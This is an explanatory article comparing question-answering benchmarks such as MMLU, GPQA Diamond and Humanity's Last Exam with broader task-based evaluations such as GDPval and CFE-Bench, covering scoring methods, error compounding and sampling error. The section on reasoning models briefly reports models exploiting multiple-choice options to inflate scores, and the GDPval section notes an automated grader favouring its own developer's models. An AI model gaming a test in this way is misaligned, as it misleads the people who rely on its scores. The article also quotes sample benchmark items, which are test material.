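# How broad capability evaluations of frontier AI models differ from question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU

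## What is MMLU, and why did researchers start building broader evaluations?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that measures what a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, knows about 57 subjects. It is the standard example of a question-answering benchmark, which is a fixed set of short questions with reference answers, scored by the share answered correctly. A broad capability evaluation is a suite of multi-step tasks from many fields, meant to show what a model can do as well as what it knows. For example, the model might have to write a memo from a folder of company spreadsheets, or find and fix a bug in a software project.

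These are the two ends of a range. MMLU covers many subjects but consists entirely of short questions, and several current suites mix short questions with long tasks.

### How MMLU works

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted a test as broad as the text used to train language models, which by then included all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. Models had reached human level on earlier tests of language skill in about a year. Students collected the new questions from free online material, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

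Every MMLU question has four options. One example from high school mathematics reads, "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to add 1 would choose 75.

Scoring needs no human marker. The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and the question with its lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the letters A, B, C and D. The tester takes the most probable of these letters as the model's answer and checks it against the key. In this original procedure, the model doesn't write out any working.

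Random guessing scores 25% on average, so that is the effective bottom of the scale. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. The largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, scored 43.9%, which would mean it knew about a quarter of the answers. This assumption is crude, since a test-taker can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, but it shows how much of a middling score can be luck. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing.

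Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores for comparison, one measured and one estimated. Workers without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The expert figure, 89.8%, is an estimate that combines 95th-percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) with educated guesses for subjects where no such score existed. No group of experts took MMLU to produce this figure, so when a company announces that its model has passed the expert level, the company is comparing the model with an estimate.

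Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because it is simple to mark. Some researchers at the time thought the future of testing lay in having models write text freely, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that free text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. They also found that GPT-3 could describe a procedure but fail to apply it. It could complete a sentence spelling out the order of operations in arithmetic, but then completed "(1+1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten worst subjects were in science and mathematics and relied on calculation. MMLU could detect that weakness because calculation errors lead to wrong answers, but it could not test whether a model could carry out a piece of work with many steps and deliver the result.

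### Harder question sets

As models improved, researchers mostly kept the format and made the questions harder. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten options each, which lowers the expected score from blind guessing to 10%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models typically score 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, and it separates them better, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo about one point apart on MMLU and nine on MMLU-Pro.

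GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. They are the hardest part of GPQA, a set of 448 questions intended to be unanswerable with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists scored 65% on the full set, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with free use of the web.

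*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly drops multiple choice. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists. About three quarters require a short exact answer, such as a number or a phrase, and the remaining 24% offer five or more options. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This selection partly explains the very low scores at launch, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

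Those scores have since risen. Stanford HAI puts the best result of 2025 at 38.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, compared with roughly 90% for human experts in their own fields. The top figure in late 2026 is 74.2%, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, but that model had access to tools, so its result is not directly comparable to the launch scores. For GPQA Diamond, LLM Reference, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in a run that the research group Epoch AI began in October 2026.

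| Question set | Answer format | Human reference | Top score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four options | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | Above 90%, several models, by January 2025 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | None given | 91.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 81.2% (experts) | 96.4%, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mostly short exact answers | About 90% (experts in their own fields) | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 |

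Three of these four sets are close to saturation, meaning the best models score near the ceiling and the benchmark no longer reliably separates them. In early 2026, the fifteen leading models on MMLU-Pro were within about four points of each other. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, a tenth of a point below Gemini 4 Argon. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a point, so that difference is too small to be meaningful. Humanity's Last Exam still separates models. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra is 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

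### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI made these models widely known with o1-preview in September 2024. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 87.7% and became the first to pass the expert baseline.

Much of that gain was real. But from about this time a high score on a question set became harder to interpret, and the shrinking room at the top was only part of the reason. (On MMLU there is even less room than the scale suggests, because some of its answer keys are wrong.)

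One difficulty is that the testing procedure had changed. MMLU was designed to measure the knowledge a model had picked up in training, based on a single-letter answer. A reasoning model cannot be tested that way, since it always writes its reasoning first. Its score reflects both what it knows and what it can work out in several thousand words, so it measures something different from GPT-3's 43.9%.

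Multiple-choice options can also inflate scores. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, sometimes with the options and sometimes without. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than the same models answering in free text. Some of this gain came from information in the options, which a person with a real problem could not supply.

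Multiple-choice benchmarks also differ from how people mostly use models. Raman and colleagues point out that three of the four datasets in OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview were multiple-choice. They contrast this with an analysis of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, in which 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions and most people wanted the model to produce something.

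A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond can answer difficult, well-posed science questions, which no model could do in 2020. But the score doesn't show that the model can do a scientist's work. "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that a high score on its own benchmark "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because the exam consists of structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research. Its submission rules also excluded open-ended questions, for much the same reason that MMLU has no free-text answers. Researchers who wanted to know whether a model could do a scientist's work had to build a different kind of test.

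### Earlier attempts at breadth

Researchers wanted broader evaluations before reasoning models existed. BIG-bench, released in 2022, contains 204 tasks contributed by about 450 researchers, on topics from linguistics to software development. It was much more varied than MMLU, but most of its tasks still asked the model to choose an option or write a short piece of text that a program could check.

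Later that year, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) expanded the range of measurements more than the range of tasks. It tested 30 models under the same conditions and measured accuracy along with properties such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), bias and efficiency. According to a count cited by Raman and colleagues, multiple-choice questions still make up 32% of HELM's tasks.

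"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long paper from Microsoft Research in March 2023, took nearly the opposite approach. The researchers had early access to GPT-4 and distrusted standard benchmarks because the model might have seen the questions in training. They instead improvised problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and had GPT-4 draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. The examples showed readers what the model could produce, but did not provide a score or a fixed set of tasks for comparing it with later models. The researchers called their approach somewhat subjective and informal. AGI-Benchmark 1.0, a set of 27 tasks on which another group tried o1-preview in 2024, belongs to the same line of work.

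By 2024, researchers had tests that were easy to mark and compare but required little more than an answer, and demonstrations of real work that were hard to repeat. Much of the effort since then has gone into tests of real work that are also easy to mark and compare, using long tasks with a fixed set-up and a stated marking method.

### Where current suites fall in the range

A test's place in the range depends mainly on what the model has to do and submit. The number of subjects a test covers and the use of the word "task" are poor guides.

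The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes examples from nearly every stage. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations. Short questions carry a quarter of the total weight, with 3,000 testing factual recall and 1,000 listed under Humanity's Last Exam. Research-level physics problems make up another tenth. They require long work, but each answer is a number, a formula or a short function that a program can check. Another twentieth comes from questions about long professional documents, and the model answers these questions in its own words.

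The remaining 60% consists of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or files. The tasks least like MMLU imitate business projects lasting several weeks. For each one, the model gets a written brief and sometimes thousands of source files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents. The index score therefore averages results on tasks as different as recalling a fact and preparing papers for a board meeting, so two models with different strengths can get the same score.

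Giving a model tools does not by itself make a question-answering benchmark a broader evaluation. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes software for running many benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, inside one framework for agents. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex receives one of the 198 science questions, picks an option and saves its letter in a text file, which the software compares with the answer key. The same framework includes a version of MMLU in 15 languages. It counts this version as 210,630 tasks, but each is still a short question with four options.

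## What do broad evaluations try to measure that a knowledge test does not?

The writer of a test question picks out the relevant facts and decides what form the answer should take. Someone doing a real job has to do both themselves. Broad evaluations therefore test six abilities besides knowledge: combining knowledge from several fields, keeping intermediate results correct over many steps, finding the relevant material in long sources, using tools, recovering from errors, and delivering a usable product. The names of these abilities vary between evaluations, and a single task usually requires several of them.

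### The six abilities

Some broad evaluations test whether a model can use ideas from different subjects in the same piece of reasoning. Each MMLU question belongs to just one of the benchmark's 57 subjects. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses 615 questions from business-school case studies, chosen to cut across subjects. In one, the model must value a luxury carmaker at its stock-market launch, then work out how the value would change if a currency fell sharply and the managers responded in different ways. This requires finance, some economics and a sense of what managers can realistically do.

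To keep intermediate results correct, a model has to get each value or assumption right and still be using it ten steps later. It can fail by miscalculating a value, or by calculating it correctly and later using a different one.

Finding relevant material means locating the few passages that matter in a long source, even when others look similar. In OpenAI's retrieval test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. For conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, published five months later, lists 96.3%. Models have nearly mastered this kind of search, but it is the easier kind because the tester specifies which passage to find. In a workplace task, the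 model often has to work out for itself which passages matter.

Using tools means operating software such as a search engine, spreadsheet or command line and interpreting the results. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, so the size of the gap means little, but a model can answer nearly all the science questions correctly and still fail most of the workflow tasks.

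Recovering from errors means noticing that something has gone wrong, or that the situation has changed, and altering course. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests in unfamiliar environments, treats this as part of planning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines planning as finding a path to a goal while "course correcting as new information appears". GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The test also covers exploration, modelling and goal-setting, so the scores don't isolate recovery, but they suggest that weaknesses of this kind can disappear quickly.

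A usable product is a document, spreadsheet, program or other result that the person who asked for it could use with little further work. It has to be complete as well as mostly correct. Patel and colleagues marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Some of the criteria were probably dispensable, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge for the more subjective questions, but someone may still have to redo a report that lacks one important element.

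### The same accounting rule as a question and as a task

An invented example shows how the two kinds of test divide up the work. Under accrual accounting, a business records income in the month in which it earns the money, whenever the money arrives. A four-option question on this rule might read:

> A band plays a concert on 30 October and receives its $40,000 fee on 14 November. In which month should its accrual accounts show the fee?

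The options are October, November, half in each month, and the month in which the band signed the contract. The answer is October.

In the workplace version, the model receives a folder with three months of bank statements, the concert contracts, a card statement and the tour manager's emails. The model must produce a spreadsheet showing the band's profit and loss for October, with a one-page summary for the band's manager. GDPval, a set of workplace tasks from OpenAI, includes a similar real job, a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses that job to illustrate its own study.

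Suppose the bank statements show $310,000 arriving in October. According to one of the contracts, $60,000 of this is a deposit for a concert in December. The $40,000 for the concert on 30 October appears only in the November statement. If nothing else needs adjusting, the band's October income is $310,000 − $60,000 + $40,000 = $290,000.

A model that only adds up the October receipts reports $310,000. One that removes the deposit but never checks November reports $250,000. One that finds the late payment but misses the deposit reports $350,000. All three might have answered the four-option question correctly. A model that gets the income right could still get the costs wrong, for instance by counting a hotel bill twice because it appears in both an email and the card statement.

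| What the tester wants to know | Four-option question | Workplace task |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the rule? | Yes, apart from lucky guesses | Only indirectly, since a wrong total can have other causes |
| Does it notice that the rule applies? | No, because the question names the rule | Yes, if the request doesn't mention the rule |
| Can it combine accounting with reading contracts? | No | Yes |
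| Can it find the late payment and the deposit? | No | Yes |
| Does it carry the right figures through to the total? | No | Yes, if the grader inspects the workings |
| Can it operate a spreadsheet? | No | Yes |
| Does it catch its own mistakes? | No | Only if the tester keeps a record of its actions |
| Could the manager use the result? | No | Yes |

The task measures more than the question does, but it takes much longer to prepare and grade. A professional might need half a day to produce a reference answer, and another hour or more to grade each attempt. In that time a tester could run thousands of questions covering most of the accounting syllabus, while the task covers only a handful of rules. A failed task is also harder to diagnose, so it helps to give the model both versions. If it picks October in the question but reports $310,000 in the task, it can recall the rule but failed to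 apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3 could describe the order of operations in arithmetic but not follow it.

If the request tells the model to use accrual accounting and look for late payments in the November statement, the task no longer tests whether the model can notice these things for itself.

### How errors compound

A long task can fail at any step. If a model must get all n steps right, and gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

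| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Small differences in accuracy on single questions can become large differences on long tasks, which is one of the better reasons for testing long tasks directly. Two models that score 95% and 99% on single questions look similar, and on a nearly saturated benchmark a few faulty answer keys might explain the difference. Over 20 steps of the same difficulty, the first model would get every step right 36% of the time and the second 82%.

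But the formula assumes that mistakes are permanent, and a model that can check its work may find in step 12 that it went wrong in step 5. Success then depends on how many errors the model fixes as well as how many it makes. If it catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its reliability per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. With p at 95% and c at 80%, reliability per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, even though the model is no better at performing each step.

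Checking can also introduce errors. If the same model changes 1% of its correct steps to incorrect ones, its per-step reliability falls to about 98% and its chance of completing the task to 67%. Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. The model gets a clear signal when a program crashes or a balance sheet doesn't balance, but nothing in the spreadsheet shows that it failed to find a payment.

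Independence can also fail because tasks vary in difficulty. A model might be perfect on half of its tasks and 90% reliable per step on the other half. Its average per-step reliability would be 95%, which predicts a success rate of about 36% on 20-step tasks if errors are independent. But the model would complete (100% + 12%)/2 = 56% of them, because its errors cluster in the hard tasks. A model's average score on short questions is therefore not enough to predict its success on long tasks.

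### Lost intermediate results in CFE-Bench

In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens between the first and last steps of solving a problem. Their benchmark, CFE-Bench, dates from February 2026 and has 449 problems from university courses, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. Of these, 144 include an image. In one problem, a heavy block slides towards a small puck that stands some distance from a wall, and the model has to give a formula for how close the block gets to the wall.

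By the report's definitions, CFE-Bench is closer to a question-answering benchmark than to a broad evaluation, because it has fixed answers and gives the model no files or tools. But it has no multiple-choice questions, and its problems take many steps. A problem counted as solved only if every requested quantity was right. The best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 55.5%. GPT-5.2 solved 48.8%. Gao and colleagues capped the models' reasoning at 16,000 tokens, which may have lowered some of their scores.

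To find where solutions went wrong, Gao and colleagues divided each instructor's solution into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers, about 11 per problem on average. A language model proposed the divisions and human annotators reviewed them. The researchers then ran three tests on Gemini 3 Flash, using the problems it had failed.

In the first test, the model received the problem and the correct answers to all earlier sub-questions, and had to answer only the next one. For most steps in the chain, it was right about 80% to 90% of the time. So the model could usually perform the individual steps of problems it had failed to solve.

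In the second test, the researchers supplied more and more of the chain, either as sub-questions alone or with their answers, and then asked for the final answer. The answers helped much more than the sub-questions, especially in the middle of the chain, where a step tends to combine several earlier results. In the third test, they supplied one sub-question with its answer, which helped nearly as much as a long run of sub-questions without answers.

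Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty was deriving and retaining correct intermediate results, more than seeing how to break the problem down. The compounding formula is consistent with this. If each step succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, a chain of 11 independent steps would succeed only 9% to 31% of the time, so the model could fail often even if it were capable of every step.

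In this experiment, an intermediate answer is also a hint, and in some problems it may have given away the only hard part. The tests also can't distinguish a value that the model never derived from one that it derived and later dropped. They cover one model, a smaller and faster member of its family, and only the problems it got wrong. Models have improved a great deal since February 2026, so the percentages describe that generation. Still, the experiment shows how a model can be good at nearly every step in a problem and fail the problem anyway, even with no files to search and no software to operate.

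### How GDPval's tasks were made

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Its name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), and its designers started from economic statistics, whereas MMLU's designers started from school and university subjects.

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. GPT-4o classified the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This produced five occupations per sector, except for retail, which has four.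 Together, workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

The occupations in GDPval include software developers, lawyers and accountants, as well as registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. GDPval covers only the work that people in these jobs do at a computer, so a nurse's tasks can include writing up a consultation but not moving a patient.

Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed to the full set. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced in response. At least three people reviewed each task, with an average of five. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided.

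Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and their headline results come from this public subset. The median public task took a professional five hours, and the longest took 100 hours.

The *GDPval* conference poster (2026) includes one of the benchmark's tasks, in which the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and has to produce a PDF guide to booking the club's guest lodgings. It receives one document listing the steps and another containing screenshots. The guide has to be complete, easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen. Almost all the knowledge needed is in the files, so the task reveals little about what the model knows. It mainly tests whether the model can assemble a usable product, which a four-option question could hardly test.

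### How professionals compared the work

In GDPval, which has no answer key, professionals from the relevant occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then ranked the finished work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The score, called "wins or ties", is the share of comparisons in which graders ranked the model's work at least as high as the professional's.

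The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The graders also disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them. Pairs of human graders averaged 71% agreement. Two graders tossing coins to pick a winner would average 50%, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging nearly 2,000 comparisons removes most of the random disagreement, but not the effect of preferences that graders share, such as for attractive slides.

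OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, though it still recommends using human experts. The grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which human graders agreed with each other. Its agreement was lower when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, some because they required internet access and others because they involved programming languages that the grader couldn't run.

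### GDPval results from 2025 to 2026

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. (The paper also describes this as "just over half the tasks", although 47.6% is less than half.) TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives other models' figures from OpenAI's chart. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

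| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | First results, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | First results, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | First results, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

The April figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which doesn't state whether people or the automated grader judged the outputs. Given how the grader scored OpenAI's models, this matters for the lead over Claude, which is under five points, but hardly for the overall rise from 2025.

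OpenAI's later launch tables omit this measure. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement, reports GDPval-AA, a version by Artificial Analysis that rates models on a different scale. The September tables for GPT-6 Astra include neither. The April figures are therefore several model generations old.

In the first round, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 made few such errors and lost mainly because of formatting. A four-option test would not reveal any of these failures. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

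GPT-5 also did better when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it general instructions to convert its documents into images, look at them and fix any problems before submitting. It inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, so the model was still missing many visible errors.

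A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved, since someone has to review the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed between four and five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, for an expected total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 finished a task 90 times as fast as the professional, but it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been slower than working alone. If review still took as long and ties counted as good enough, a model that won or tied 85% of the time would make the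 process about 2.3 times as fast.

The score also depends on whose work the model's is compared with. The professionals in GDPval worked without AI, which is less and less typical. Zeinali and colleagues collected a second set of reference work for the public tasks from experts who used AI. The model they tested, GLM 5.2, matched or beat this work only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts. An AI judge made these comparisons, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 23 of the 32 cases the researchers checked, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

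### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval covers knowledge work that one person can do alone at a computer. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the Department of Labor lists, or 14%. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so a result for lawyers or pharmacists is weak evidence of how well a model can do that profession's work.

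GDPval also tests some of the six abilities more thoroughly than others. Half of the public tasks come with one reference file or none, so finding relevant material is often easy. The simulated business projects in Artificial Analysis' index, some with thousands of files, make this much harder. Because GDPval's graders see only the finished work, they can't tell a model that made no mistakes from one that made several and fixed them.

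Every task is a single, detailed request, which may be the most important limit. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. The model cannot ask what the client meant, show a draft or learn halfway through that the budget has changed. In many jobs, people spend much of their time working out what to do, but here the professional who wrote the task has already done that work.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model less context by cutting the task requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions no longer explained where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

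## What did the 27-task evaluation of OpenAI's o1 show?

In September 2024, within weeks of the release of o1-preview, more than 70 researchers published *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2024), a study of how the model did on 27 kinds of task. The researchers came from departments including computing, radiology, pharmacy and poultry science. They argued that people can manipulate standard benchmarks, and that these are often too narrow to show what a model can do. They called their own suite AGI-Benchmark 1.0, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

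The study is an early example of researchers explicitly contrasting a test suite with MMLU. Zhong and colleagues describe MMLU as mainly question answering and multiple choice, and AGI-Benchmark 1.0 as a test of multi-step reasoning in unfamiliar situations. They also claim that their suite "resists manipulation and memorization". However, many of its tasks were short questions from public collections, and most of its results rest on about ten examples or fewer. The study is strongest where a specialist read the model's full answer and explained its errors.

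### The five groups of tasks

Zhong and colleagues sorted the 27 tasks into five groups, which they call cognitive faculties.

| Group | Tasks | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Language inference, logic puzzles, high-school mathematics, college mathematics, analogies, anthropology and geology | Prove that the first n whole numbers can be joined in some order into a number divisible by 7 |
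| Planning | Robot commands, investing, public health policy, translation from Cherokee, medical questions | Write code to control a four-wheeled robot |
| Creation and design | Programming, room layouts, chip design, turning tables into text, art education, educational measurement | Place a bed, two nightstands and a wardrobe in a bedroom |
| Diagnosis | Radiology reports, health records, sentiment analysis, random processes, medical genetics | Summarise the findings of a chest scan |
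| Reflection | Science questions, student writing, anonymising medical notes, social media, summarising news | Remove the private details from a doctor's note |

o1 worked from text prompts, with no tools and no files to search. Zhong and colleagues discuss agents that can run software and remember earlier work, but only as a future use for o1.

"Evaluation of OpenAI o1: Opportunities and Challenges of AGI" reported that o1-preview often matched or exceeded human performance. Its headline results include an 83.3% success rate on competitive programming problems, 100% on high-school mathematics, better radiology reports than other models and better chip-design answers than a specialised model. The paper concluded that the overall results showed "significant progress towards artificial general intelligence".

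### Short questions under ambitious headings

The tasks required less than their group names suggest. The investing task, grouped under "planning", included questions such as what an ARIMA model is and how it helps predict the stock market. (ARIMA is a standard statistical method for forecasting a series from its past values.) The reference answer is one sentence long. A finance student could answer from a textbook, without planning an investment or looking at any market data. Zhong and colleagues list several numerical measures for this task, including forecasting error, but report no figures for any of them.

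The "planning" category also includes ten multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams. One asks which of two fatty acids is essential, with "both of the above" among the options. MMLU contains the same kind of question. The robot task is closer to practical work because the model had to write a program, but the published example only moves the robot forward at a constant speed. Zhong and colleagues call the code precise and reliable but do not describe testing it on a robot or in a simulator.

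The "reflection" group includes questions from SciQ, a public set of 13,679 multiple-choice science exam questions. For one question, the model had to name the effect that deflects global winds (the Coriolis effect). In the social media task, it read a post and answered with a number, such as 1 for positive, 2 for neutral or 3 for negative.

For the health-record task, listed under "diagnosis", Zhong and colleagues used summaries of medical journal articles from 1987 to 1991 instead of health records, and asked the model to sort each into one of 23 categories. Their prompt calls all 23 "cardiovascular diseases", although the list includes parasitic, eye and animal diseases. For an article about 86 cases of bacterial meningitis, the model chose nervous system diseases, but the answer key had bacterial infections. Bacterial meningitis fits both categories, so this item tests whether the model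 agrees with an indexing scheme, not whether it understands the illness.

In the language inference task, o1 had to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence names the winner of a year's supply of car wax and the second says that nobody won it. Zhong and colleagues used two items from each of five datasets, the largest of which has 433,000 items. Someone guessing among the three labels would get both items from a dataset right one time in nine. Zhong and colleagues conclude from these ten items that the model has "advanced reasoning ability and domain-specific knowledge".

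Eight of the 27 tasks mainly asked the model to pick an option or assign a label: language inference, logic puzzles, medical questions, science questions, health records, sentiment, social media and medical genetics. High-school mathematics, random processes and analogies mostly required short answers that could be checked against a key. AGI-Benchmark 1.0 was meant to move away from such questions, though they can be hard and worth asking.

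### A disputed answer key

The logic puzzles are ten multiple-choice questions from LogiQA, which draws on China's civil service exam. Zhong and colleagues write that o1-preview did extremely well on them, but five of its ten answers differed from the official key. They argue that the key is not necessarily accurate, and they found the model's reasoning more convincing.

Answer keys do contain errors, but one of the disputed puzzles shows why this argument is risky. In the puzzle, type A robots recognise colours, type B robots recognise shapes, and type C robots recognise neither. Two robots are told to pick up a red ball. Robot 1 picks up a red square, and robot 2 picks up a basketball. Asked what must be true, the model answered that robot 1 is type A and robot 2 is type B, because a type C robot would be unlikely to get half of the instruction right by chance.

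That is a reasonable guess about what is probable, but the question asks what must be true. Either robot could be type C and have picked at random. The only certain conclusion is that robot 1 is not type B, since it ignored shape, and robot 2 is not type A, since it ignored colour. This was one of the four options, and the model listed it as true before choosing the "more specific" answer.

A tester who suspects errors in an answer key should have someone check every item without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the items the model got wrong can raise its score but never lower it.

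### Sampling error in small and large tests

The coding task used all 12 problems from three contests on LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. The model had three attempts at each problem, and LeetCode's automatic judge checked whether its programs were correct and fast enough. The model solved 10 problems. In one of the two failures, its first program was correct but too slow, and its attempts to speed the program up introduced errors.

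A score of 83.3% on 12 problems is an estimate of how often the model would solve problems of this kind. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of problems. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a tester drew many samples of problems and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

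Most testers use a version of MMLU with 14,042 test questions. For a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/14,042), or about 0.25 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about half a point either way. For a score of 10 out of 12, the same method gives 83% ± 21 points, or 62% to 104%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem with small samples and runs from about 55% to 95%. It includes every true success rate at which a result of 10 out of 12 would not be surprising.

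| Result | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| High-school mathematics, 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
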